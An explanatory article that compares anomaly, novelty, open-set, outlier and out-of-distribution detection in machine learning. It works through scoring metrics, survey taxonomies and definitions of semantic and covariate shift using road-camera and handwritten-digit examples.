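# Anomaly Detection, Novelty Detection, Open-Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection: How the Categories Fit Together

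## What problem do these research fields share, and where do their names come from?

Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are machine learning research fields that all aim to build systems that can detect when an input is unlike the data they learned from. Outlier detection, an older subject in statistics, addresses the related problem of finding the odd items in a dataset that the analyst already has in full. The work matters most where a wrong answer does harm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of all five subjects, gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene or object unlike anything in its training data.

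### The closed-world assumption

A camera above a road feeds pictures to software that sorts whatever passes into cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Its engineers trained it on correctly labelled daytime pictures. Then a horse walks down the road. Some weeks later snow falls, and the cars that pass are covered in it. In spring a cycle path opens nearby, and the share of bicycles in what passes rises from 10% to 40%.

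Let X be the picture and Y its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, so it covers both how often bicycles pass and what pictures of bicycles tend to look like. The training pictures are a sample from it. Most machine-learning models rely on the closed-world assumption (sometimes called "closed-set"), which holds that the inputs a model receives in use are independent draws from that same distribution. Inputs that satisfy it are in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Strictly, the assumption fails in all three examples: the horse brings a new class (semantic shift), the snow changes the look of known classes (covariate shift), and the cyclists change only the proportions (label shift). No single picture from the cyclists' month looks odd, though, so someone would notice that shift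 only by comparing whole months.

Authors state the assumption differently. *Open Horizons* (2025), a paper on image classifiers that face new classes, treats it as sound for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, because the ten classes are fixed and known in advance. On that reading, the horse breaks the assumption but the snow does not. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, rules out both unseen classes and unseen distributions. This difference contributes to a disagreement over whether a detector should flag the snow at all.

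The software's last step is usually the softmax function, which takes one raw score per class, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. The resulting values are positive and add up to 1, but the classes don't include "none of these". If the horse produces raw scores of 1 for car, 2 for bicycle and 5 for pedestrian, the softmax assigns a 94% probability to pedestrian.

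The exponential contributes to the problem because it turns modest gaps between raw scores into large gaps between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average probability of 91%. They call such failures silent because nothing in the output warns the operator. An unknown object does not necessarily leave every class with a low probability. Bendale (2016) points to "fooling" images, which produce high scores for a class they look nothing like.

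### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade a detector

Most methods work the same way. The detector computes a number for each input, called the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. In Valdenegro-Toro's version, an input counts as OOD if its score is at or above the threshold, and as in-distribution if it is below. Some methods reverse the scale. Most of the research goes into finding a better score, while choosing the threshold is more of a management decision about how many false alarms an operator will tolerate.

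Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the score that became the field's baseline. It is the largest of the class probabilities, and a low value suggests that the input may be out-of-distribution. The classifier already produces it, so it requires no extra computation.

An invented example shows how researchers grade such a detector. The detector receives ten pictures from the road camera, five of known road users by day and five of horses. Each picture's strangeness is 1 minus its maximum softmax probability. The known road users score 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.40, and the horses score 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60.

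Researchers usually evaluate detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, this curve shows the share of positives the detector catches (the true-positive rate) and the share of negatives it mistakes for positives (the false-positive rate). The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, five horses and five known road users make 25 pairs. The horse at 0.10 outranks two of the known road users, the horse at 0.30 outranks four, and each of the other three horses outranks all five. The horse therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

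Researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. Yang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positives, so this is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known inputs. With only five known pictures, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to be just above 0.40. The detector then also accepts two of the five horses, those at 0.10 and 0.30, as ordinary traffic. That is a false-positive rate of 40%, which is poor despite the respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.84.

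The false-positive rate also depends on which class is called "positive". Valdenegro-Toro gives that label to the OOD inputs. The detector then has to catch all five horses, so the threshold drops to 0.10, three of the five known road users are wrongly flagged as OOD, and the rate becomes 60%. The AUROC is 0.84 under either convention. Anyone comparing false-positive rates across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

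Neither grade depends on how common horses are. At a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags four in five horses and one in five known road users. If one picture in a thousand shows a horse, the operator will get about 250 false alarms for every horse the detector catches. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the base rate.

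Their AUROC results are better than the noise example suggests. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, the maximum softmax probability achieved an AUROC of 95%. For the digit network and random noise, it achieved 90%, even though the network's average probability on that noise was 91%. Genuine digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the score could still rank the inputs despite being useless as a measure of confidence. The score did much worse when the OOD data resembled the training data. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% with weblogs as the OOD inputs.

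A detector with a high AUROC can still fail on some inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network to classify digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, scoring each picture by how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network confidently classified some of the clothing as digits. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses a harder case, pictures of striped textures that a standard image network classifies with high confidence. A detector that relies on the network's class scores is likely to miss these pictures. In November 2026, Valdenegro-Toro concluded that OOD detection is still far from a general solution.

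### Where the names come from

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. An experimenter repeats a measurement, gets one value that looks wrong, and has to decide whether to keep it. In 1969, Frank Grubbs, who worked at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, published the definition of an outlier that later authors quote. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) gives the same definition, that an outlier "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". The outlier may be an extreme case of ordinary random variation, in which case it should stay in the data, or it may come from a mistake in procedure or recording.

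Grubbs's worked example has ten measurements of the breaking strength of copper wire, in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The doubtful value is 596. The mean is 575.2 and the standard deviation is 8.70, so 596 lies 2.39 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of ten from a normal distribution, that would happen by chance not much more than one time in a hundred, and Grubbs recommends an investigation. A quicker test, due to Dixon, divides the gap between the two highest values by the distance from the highest to the second lowest. The result is 0.462, just under the 5% cut-off of 0.477, so this test does not reject 596. Both tests already compare a score with a threshold, and their results show that two reasonable scores can disagree about the same observation. Neither test uses a training set, and Grubbs even includes the doubtful value in the mean he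 judges it against.

The origin of the term "anomaly detection" is less clear. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in it to Grubbs (1969), who defined an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. They fairly object that "markedly" needs to be quantified. The term is now often used for industrial inspection, where good products are plentiful, defects are rare, and the training data may include a few defective items that nobody noticed.

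The reject option came from work on machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with characters spoiled by poor printing or noise in the device. Letting the machine refuse to classify some of them lowers its error rate on the rest. The best rule, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates it, is to refuse whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, published some sixty years after Chow's paper, is nearly the same rule.

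The purpose was different, however. A smudged letter is still a letter, and the machine rejects it because two readings are about equally likely. *Classification with Reject Option* calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, where the input falls in a region with little or no training data. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, summarizes the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". A bicycle half hidden behind a pedestrian is an uncertain input, while the horse classified as a pedestrian at 94% is an unknown one, even though the score doesn't suggest any uncertainty.

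Engineers who monitored machinery had long recordings of healthy gearboxes, motors and jet engines but hardly any of failing ones, so they could not train an ordinary two-class classifier. Instead, they trained on the healthy state alone and treated any departure from it as a possible fault. Moya and Hush named this approach "one-class classification" in 1996, when the term "novelty detection" was already in use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop addressed a concern that was keeping neural networks out of industry, which was that nobody could show a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He measured how far each new input departed from the training data and related that to the reliability of the network's output, testing the method on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

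Testers of face-recognition systems used the term "open set" before it reached the rest of computer vision. When a system compares faces at a gate with a watch-list, it has to handle the fact that most people at the gate are not on the list. In 2013, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the task outside such testing protocols. The paper focused on the support vector machine, then a leading classifier. In its linear form, it draws a flat boundary and assigns everything on one side to a class. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, the "dog" side extends without limit, so a raccoon that falls there is labelled a dog however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise its known classes and also limit how far each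 label extended.

"Out-of-distribution detection" is the newest of the names. Yang and colleagues date it to 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, posted the previous October, appeared at a conference. By then deep networks were moving into practical use, and researchers were worried about classifiers that were already trained. Hendrycks and Gimpel imagine a medical diagnosis model that gives confident answers on difficult cases it should have passed to a doctor.

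The fields started with different materials and, unsurprisingly, drifted apart. Factory inspectors had normal samples that weren't divided into classes, face-recognition testers had a labelled gallery, and deep-learning researchers had a trained network and other people's datasets to test it on. Each community built its tests from what it had, and a good result on one test was weak evidence of how a method would do on another. Yang and colleagues describe the fields as having developed in isolation. Salehi and colleagues give an example of the duplication this caused. The idea of training a detector with sample outliers appeared as "outlier exposure", as "background modeling" and as a form of semi-supervised anomaly detection, and each field thought it was new.

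Surveys have not settled the vocabulary. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which concerns an electronic nose for diseased plant roots, uses a "novelty score" to build an "open-set classifier". *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles* expands OOD as "out-of-domain" and discusses it under the heading of novelty detection. The names for types of shift vary too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) connects unknown classes with "concept shift", a term that Valdenegro-Toro reserves for labels whose meaning changes over time or between regions. Valdenegro-Toro allows new classes as a case of covariate shift, but Yang and colleagues would call them semantic shift. A paper that says a method "detects covariate shift" can therefore mean that it detects the snow, or that it detects a new class such as the horse.

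## How does one map place the five detection tasks?

Yang and colleagues put all five tasks under one heading, "generalized OOD detection", and sort them with four either-or questions. The questions separate the tasks by the kind of difference that matters and by what else the system has to do:

1. Is the change to detect a covariate shift or a semantic shift?
2. Do the in-distribution data form one class or several?
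3. Does the system also have to classify the in-distribution inputs?
4. Does the system train on one set and then judge new inputs (the inductive setting), or does it receive all the data at once and pick out the odd items (the transductive setting)?

### The same digits in every task

Yang and colleagues take most of their small examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its ten classes are enough to illustrate every part of the map.

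A detector trained only on zeros and then given all ten digits should accept the zeros and flag the rest. The change is semantic, there is one known class, and the detector doesn't have to classify anything. This task is called both semantic anomaly detection and one-class novelty detection. Yang and colleagues treat them as one problem with two motives. People who look for anomalies expect errors, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties want to learn from what they find, for instance by adding the new digit to the training set.

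The standard test repeats this with each digit in turn as the normal class. MNIST contains the digits in roughly equal numbers, so about nine in ten test images are anomalies. That is a strange way to test a detector of rare events, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of anomalies.

The maximum softmax probability is useless here because, with a single class, it is always 1. Training is also a problem because, as Salehi and colleagues point out, a network that sees only one label can meet its objective by giving that label to every input. They report this failure in Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map normal inputs close to one point and then scores a new input by its distance from that point. After enough rounds of training, the network maps every input to that point, including sevens.

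One remedy is to turn the single class into several. The engineer transforms each training image in a few known ways, such as rotations, and trains the network to recognize which transformation was applied. A network trained this way on sevens should do badly on an unfamiliar digit, so the total probability it gives to the right answers can serve as a score. The method only works if the transformed images look different from one another, so it suits sevens better than zeros, which look much the same upside down.

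Suppose the detector now trains on the digits 0 to 5 and is tested on all ten. If it only has to separate known digits from unknown ones, the task is multi-class novelty detection. The output is still binary, but the engineer can use the six labels to build the detector, and the softmax score works again.

If the system also has to name each known digit, the task becomes open-set recognition, and the scoring changes. Suppose the test has 600 known and 400 unknown digits, and the engineer sets the threshold so that the system accepts 40 (10%) of the unknown digits. It also accepts 540 of the known digits but mislabels 27 of them. Its score on the known digits is 90% (540 of 600) for novelty detection, but 85.5% (513 of 600) for open-set recognition, which also requires the correct label.

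Yang and colleagues put OOD detection in the same place as open-set recognition, but the two are usually tested differently. In OOD detection, the model trains on a whole dataset, and the unknown inputs come from other datasets. For example, all ten digits would be known, and the unknowns could be pictures of clothing.

They give no digit example for covariate shift, where the usual benchmark is MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection dataset. In an equivalent digit task, a detector trained on clean digits would have to flag scratched or smeared ones. A scratched 3 is still a 3, so the label hasn't changed. This is sensory anomaly detection, which also covers detecting forged signatures and paintings.

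The last task, outlier detection, has no training stage. The system receives all the data at once and has to find the outliers, such as ten other digits mixed in with 990 zeros. The in-distribution is whatever makes up the majority, and an outlier may differ from it by class or by appearance. The main use of outlier detection in computer vision is cleaning datasets, so researchers can also evaluate it indirectly, by measuring how well a classifier performs after training on the cleaned data.

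| Task | Change to detect | Known classes | Must it classify known inputs? | How the data arrive | Digit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | One or several, treated as a whole | No | Training, then testing | Clean digits known, scratched ones to flag |
| Semantic anomaly detection / one-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | Training, then testing | Zeros known, 1 to 9 to flag |
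| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | Training, then testing | 0 to 5 known, 6 to 9 to flag |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Training, then testing | The same, with each known digit named |
| OOD detection | Usually semantic | Usually several | Yes, with exceptions | Training, then testing | 0 to 9 known and named, clothing to flag |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | No | All at once | 990 zeros and 10 strays |

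Four either-or questions allow sixteen combinations. Four of those make no sense, because a single class leaves nothing to classify, and the map includes most of the rest. One missing combination that matters in practice is detecting a covariate shift while classifying several classes. A road camera has to do this if it should classify cars and bicycles and also flag them under snow. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some work called OOD detection attempts this, and they call the topic controversial.

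### Why sensory and semantic anomalies need different detectors

Yang and colleagues take the division between sensory and semantic anomalies from a 2020 paper by Ahmed and Courville and from *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020). The review describes sensory anomalies as deviations in low-level features such as edges and textures, like a cut in a carpet. Semantic anomalies are deviations in the object or concept, like a dog among cats.

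Semantic anomalies are hard to detect because pixels are a poor guide to concepts. A 1 drawn as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide covers 40 pixels. Moving it three pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, but it is still a 1. Adding a bar ten pixels long and two thick at the top left of the original changes only 20 pixels, but turns it into a 7. A detector that compares raw pixels would therefore score the shifted 1 as more anomalous than the 7. Ruff and colleagues give a similar example of a white cat that is closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats. To detect the dog, a detector needs features like whiskers and slit pupils, which are hard to learn without labels.

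According to Yang and colleagues, most methods for detecting one kind of anomaly also work for the other, but some are specialized. For example, methods that examine the fine-grained frequencies in an image are good at catching adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, but may be unsuitable for finding new classes.

### How the framework changed

Yang and colleagues posted their survey in October 2021 and were still revising it in January 2024, the year the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it. They changed where they placed OOD detection during that time, so two papers can cite the survey for different maps. In the first version, OOD detection was a super-category that included other tasks. By July 2022 they were writing that OOD detection "solves the same problem as open-set recognition", and the journal version keeps that view. Both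 later versions add that OOD detection covers a broader range of learning tasks and allows more kinds of solution, which keeps a little of the super-category idea.

The boundaries between the tasks are also less clear than they appear in the diagram. OOD detection sits beside open-set recognition partly because both have to classify known inputs. But a note under the diagram exempts density-based OOD methods, which estimate how likely an input is without needing classes. Without classification, such a method is hard to distinguish from multi-class novelty detection. Similarly, the definition of semantic anomaly detection restricts the normal data to one class, but a later remark splits the task into one-class and multi-class versions to match novelty detection. The journal version also lists industrial monitoring as a use of OOD detection, while keeping industrial inspection under sensory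 anomaly detection.

The journal version adds a rule that distinguishes covariate from semantic shift by the intention behind the change. A shift is covariate if someone changes the inputs without meaning to change the labels, and semantic if they mean to change the content. The rule suits people who build benchmarks, since they know what they changed. It is less useful for shifts that nobody intended, such as snow on the road.

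In 2022 Yang and colleagues counted normal inputs as the positives when grading anomaly detectors. The journal version also changes this convention, counting anomalies as the positives instead. Its footnote on the change cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's practice and a query about *OpenOOD*, a benchmark by Yang, Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one.

### Clean or contaminated training data

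Salehi and colleagues, whose survey appeared at about the same time, define some of the tasks differently. They start with a dataset of N classes. In open-set recognition, the model trains on K of them and is tested on all N, so N − K classes are new. They define novelty detection as the extreme case where K is 1. With ten digits, K = 6 gives the six-against-four test and K = 1 gives zeros against the rest. The definition is simple, but it leaves no name for a system that is trained on six digits and doesn't have to tell them apart.

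Their map describes each field's usual practice better than the tree does. For example, a set of pictures might contain zeros, digits from 1 to 5, digits from 6 to 9, and clothing. Novelty-detection researchers usually train on the zeros and test with the other digits. Open-set researchers train on 0 to 5 and test with 6 to 9. OOD researchers train on all the digits and test with the clothing. The definition of open-set recognition doesn't rule out the clothing, which would also be a potential outlier in novelty detection, but researchers in those fields don't usually test with it.

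Anomaly detection differs from the other tasks on this map in its training data. Salehi and colleagues say the other tasks assume that every training example is normal, while anomaly detection uses unfiltered data that may include a few anomalies. Yang and colleagues also mention this difference, but only in a remark about nuances.

Contamination can do real damage. Ruff and colleagues write it as a mixture,

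P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of the normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of the anomalies, and η is the contamination rate. Suppose 2% of a training set of zeros are really sevens, and the detector scores an image by its density, so that a low density means strange. On some convenient scale, let a typical zero have a density of 1 under P⁺ and a zero with a slash through it 0.01. If the sevens all look alike, a seven might have a density of 1 under P⁻. Ignoring any overlap, the slashed zero ends up at 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 in the mixture and the seven at 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The detector now ranks the seven as more normal than a genuine zero.

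The result depends on the strays having something in common. If they were unrelated scribbles, each with a density of 0.001 under P⁻, a scribble would come to only 0.00002 and would still stand out. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods implicitly assume anomalies are equally likely to turn up anywhere. That assumption fails in a factory where one machine keeps producing the same defect.

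Researchers disagree about whether contamination should separate the two fields. Salehi and colleagues argue that noise is unavoidable in physical measurements, but that in many applications a clean dataset takes little effort to provide. Ruff and colleagues think entirely clean data are rather rare. They argue that people who train on "normal" data mostly assume only that the bulk of it is normal, so the two settings are effectively the same for modelling. The two groups probably have different applications in mind. A person can check a thousand images of zeros in an afternoon, but recordings from a machine are harder to check if the machine had already begun to wear when recording started. Salehi and colleagues concede that researchers use the two names interchangeably, and they review both tasks in one section.

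The names get more confusing outside computer vision. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which tests fault detectors for batteries, makes the same division but calls the contaminated case outlier detection and the clean case novelty detection. It uses anomaly detection as the general term for both.

### The awkward place of outlier detection

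Contaminated data and data that arrive all at once are different things, though they are easy to confuse. An engineer with 990 images of zeros and ten strays may only want to find the strays, which is outlier detection on Yang and colleagues' map. Another engineer may train on the same images to check next week's, so the system has to work on images it has never seen. Salehi and colleagues would call this second task anomaly detection, but in the battery benchmark's usage it would be outlier detection.

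Yang and colleagues describe outlier detection as the odd one out in their framework, because it lacks the train-and-test arrangement of the other tasks. They keep it because readers run into the term, and because an outlier is, intuitively, one kind of out-of-distribution input. The second reason is doubtful, because some authors, as Ruff and colleagues report, would define an outlier as an unlikely draw from the same distribution as the normal data. If the normal data are cats, these authors would call a LaPerm, a rare breed with curly fur, an outlier. They would call a dog an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution, and a newly bred kind of cat a novelty, because the distribution of cats has changed.

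On that usage an outlier is in-distribution by definition. Grubbs had already warned that an outlying measurement may be an extreme case of ordinary variation. The "novelty" doesn't match the tree either, because Yang and colleagues reserve that term for inputs outside every training category, and a new breed of cat still belongs to the cat category.

Ruff and colleagues note these distinctions but set them aside because essentially the same methods detect all three. That is reasonable for the detector itself, but they also note that people use the results differently: analysts often delete outliers as noise, investigate anomalies for their own sake, and update the model when they find novelties. An analyst can't tell from a single score which of these to do.

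The rule that the majority is normal also has limits. In a neighbouring task called novelty discovery, the data again arrive all at once, some of them labelled, and the aim is to find new classes among the unlabelled data. The new classes can outnumber the known ones, in which case a search for the minority would flag the wrong images.

### Point, contextual and group anomalies

An older division sorts anomalies by how much data a detector must examine to spot one. Ruff and colleagues define an input x as an anomaly if its density under the distribution of normal data, p⁺(x), is at or below a threshold τ. A single such input, like a scratched digit, is a point anomaly.

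A contextual anomaly is odd only under particular conditions, so the relevant density is p⁺(x|t), where t is the time, place or other condition. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a one-dollar Apple share, which might have been normal before 1997 but would have been an anomaly in 2021. A perfectly written digit 7 is an anomaly as the first digit of a two-digit month.

A group or collective anomaly is a set of related inputs that is unusual as a set. Each input can have a fairly high density while the joint density of the set is very low. For example, a jammed scanner might output the same image of a handwritten zero fifty times. Each image is a normal zero, but nobody writes fifty zeros that match pixel for pixel.

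Yang and colleagues leave out contextual and group anomalies because they consider point anomalies the popular case in practice and enough to explain how the tasks differ. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves many anomalies outside their tree. The jammed scanner produces no new class and no unfamiliar-looking image, so distinguishing semantic from covariate shift doesn't help to find it. The older division has the opposite weakness. It can't separate a horse on the road from a smear on the lens, because both are point anomalies.

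The two schemes can work together because they measure different things. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that sensory and semantic anomalies may overlap with the older types. For example, a car covered in snow is a sensory anomaly if the training pictures had no snow in them. If they did have snow, the same car is an anomaly only when snow is out of season, such as in July.

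Context can change a detector's output considerably. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) applies an autoencoder to ship movements. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, so a large rebuilding error suggests something unusual. The paper compares a single threshold for all traffic with separate thresholds for each context, such as ships sailing in a straight line. Out of about 108,000 test items, the single threshold flagged 234 and the separate thresholds flagged 292. Only 156 items were on both lists, so an operator would investigate quite different ships depending on the choice. These counts don't show which approach is more accurate.

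### How later surveys use the maps

Researchers who work on images and 3D scenes tend to simplify the tree. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the framework but pairs semantic shift with OOD detection and covariate shift with anomaly detection. For a self-driving car, detecting a kangaroo is then OOD detection, while detecting a familiar vehicle with an unfamiliar bullbar or trailer is anomaly detection. This pairing is easy to remember, but it leaves out semantic anomaly detection, and zeros against the rest changes from anomaly detection to OOD detection. Li and colleagues also place both Yang and colleagues' survey and Salehi and colleagues' under "generalized out-of-distribution detection", although the two surveys divide the tasks differently, so the phrase now refers to the group of fields as much as to one map of them.

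Other papers subdivide a single branch of the tree. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) keeps the five tasks and grades semantic anomalies by how similar they are to the known classes. For a digit classifier, handwritten letters would be near-OOD and clothing would be far-OOD. The distinction is useful because AUROCs can come from tests of very different difficulty. The battery benchmark makes a loosely related distinction between local anomalies, which lie close to a cluster of normal data, and global anomalies, which lie far from all normal data, but it uses the distance between measurements, not the meaning of classes.

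*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead covers only OOD detection and refers readers elsewhere for the relations between the fields. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) restates the tree as "v1", then revises it for models that learn from images and text together.

The older division is still the usual one for sensor and network data. *Clustering-Based Collective Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems* (2026) applies it to traffic between connected devices and focuses on collective anomalies, the case that the tree omits. The paper describes these as under-explored compared with point anomalies. Its method groups the traffic into clusters, pools and refines those that look normal, and then scores them for collective anomalies, a step that a detector checking only individual items would omit.

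*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) keeps all three older types and adds a fourth. Its example of a contextual anomaly is a hot brake, which is normal on a descent but alarming on level track. The fourth type is the trend anomaly, a slow drift away from the long-term baseline in which no single reading is odd, as when a wheel wears down or a ventilation filter clogs. Trend anomalies are hard to distinguish from collective ones, since the survey classifies a gradually degrading bearing as collective and a gradually wearing wheel as a trend. A detector that checks one reading at a time would miss both.

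## What exactly are semantic shift and covariate shift?

Yang and colleagues' taxonomy first divides changes into semantic and covariate shifts, so the rest of it depends on what those terms mean. Informally, the horse on the road is a semantic shift and the snow is a covariate shift. The formal definitions are less settled, and some of them, applied strictly, misclassify the horse.

Two more changes help to test them. On a second street, a camera records 70% cars, 20% bicycles and 10% pedestrians. After the council restricts through traffic, the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%. Later the council decides that people on electric scooters, whom the engineers had labelled as pedestrians, should count as cyclists. This changes some of the correct labels but not the pictures.

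### Definitions by probability

The older vocabulary comes from research on dataset shift, which means any difference between the joint distribution P(X,Y) in training and in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to bring its terms together. They rest on the two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

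Here P(X) covers how often each picture turns up, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given picture. P(Y) gives the class shares, and P(X|Y) describes what pictures of each class look like. Three kinds of shift follow:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, as with the snow.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, as with the traffic restriction.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, as with the scooters.

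The list has no separate entry for a new class. People would have labelled a picture of a horse "horse" even before the horse arrived, so one can argue that only the pictures have changed, not the labelling rule, and that the horse is therefore a covariate shift. This may be why Valdenegro-Toro allows new classes as a case of covariate shift. The entries also overlap. If every picture clearly shows one class, the traffic restriction is both a label shift and a covariate shift, because more pictures show bicycles, which changes P(X), but the label of each picture stays the same.

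Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y) and mention new classes only as an example. Li and colleagues still used this definition in 2025. It is too broad, because the traffic restriction changes P(Y) a good deal without adding anything new to detect. Semantic shift should instead be defined as a change in the support of P(Y), which is the set of classes with a probability above zero. On the second street, the support is car, bicycle and pedestrian both before and after, whereas a horse would add a fourth class. Yang and colleagues clearly mean this, because they give the condition for semantic anomaly detection as a change in P(Y) but its goal as finding samples from novel classes. They also say that a change in P(Y) naturally causes a change in P(X). This is usually true, but the scooters change P(Y) without changing P(X).

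*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) at first defines semantic shift differently, as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed. This definition fits the scooters but not the horse. It also describes a change that no detector could detect from the pictures alone. A detection score depends only on the picture, so if P(X) stays fixed, the distribution of scores does too. A detector that flagged 3% of the pictures before the council's decision will still flag 3% afterwards, whatever its threshold and however good its score. Someone would have to collect new labels to detect the change.

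*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* drops the condition on P(X), so a change in P(Y|X) is a semantic shift whether or not the pictures change. Its example is a classifier of dogs and cats that is given a picture of a fox. This definition is closer to what people mean by semantic shift, but one problem is that P(Y|X) is undefined for a picture that could never have occurred in training. P(Y|X) is the probability of the picture and label together divided by the probability of the picture, and both are zero, so strictly there is no old value to compare with the new one.

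The other problem is that the traffic restriction can again count as a semantic shift. Suppose a car is three times as likely as a bicycle to produce a certain blurred picture, and a pedestrian can't produce it. With 70% cars and 20% bicycles, the odds are 3 × 0.7 to 1 × 0.2, so the picture shows a car with a probability of 91%. Once cars and bicycles each make up 40%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%. P(Y|X) has changed for this picture, although neither class is new or looks any different.

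Definitions based on the support avoid both difficulties. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) requires that the training and test labels have no member in common, so that every test label had zero probability in training. (This is William Yang, not the Jingkang Yang of the survey.) The rule suits a benchmark made up entirely of new classes, but taken literally it would exclude a real road with one horse among a thousand cars, because cars appear in both training and test. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any class found in use but not in training as semantic shift. This definition works for mixed traffic and for a single picture, which has a class but no distribution of its own.

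*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) proposes a way to define the two shifts without using classes. It filters each image to separate the low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and colour, from the fine detail. A semantic shift changes the broad areas, while the detail that goes with them stays about the same. A covariate shift changes the detail and leaves the broad areas alone. This definition correctly treats sensor noise as a covariate shift but fails to do so for nightfall, because the average brightness of a picture is its lowest frequency. A change between two bird species that differ only in the fine pattern of their feathers would count as a covariate shift, even for a classifier trained to tell species apart.

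Citations add to the confusion. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) describes semantic shift as a change in the conditional distribution of labels and cites *ImageNet-OOD* as one of two sources for this, but *ImageNet-OOD* defines semantic shift by classes that don't overlap.

### A model with two sets of attributes

Later in the same paper, Wang and colleagues offer a second definition, which starts from how a picture comes about. On the road camera it works like this:

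1. The world is in some state z, such as a red car passing on a dry road at noon. The camera has no direct access to z.
2. The state gives rise to attributes, such as the number of wheels, the presence of a rider, the colour of the paint, the light and the weather.
3. The state also gives rise to the picture x.
4. The engineer sorts the attributes into two sets. The semantic attributes, Y_S, determine the class: wheels, bodywork and rider are enough to separate cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary freely without changing the class, as paint, light and weather do.

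A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of Y_S, and a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of Y_C. The horse has four legs and no wheels, a combination that never occurred in training, so Y_S has shifted. The snow shifts Y_C, and a horse in the snow shifts both.

The model also suggests that the two shifts will affect a classifier differently. A new value of Y_S affects features the network was trained to use, while a new value of Y_C affects features it should, ideally, have learned to ignore.

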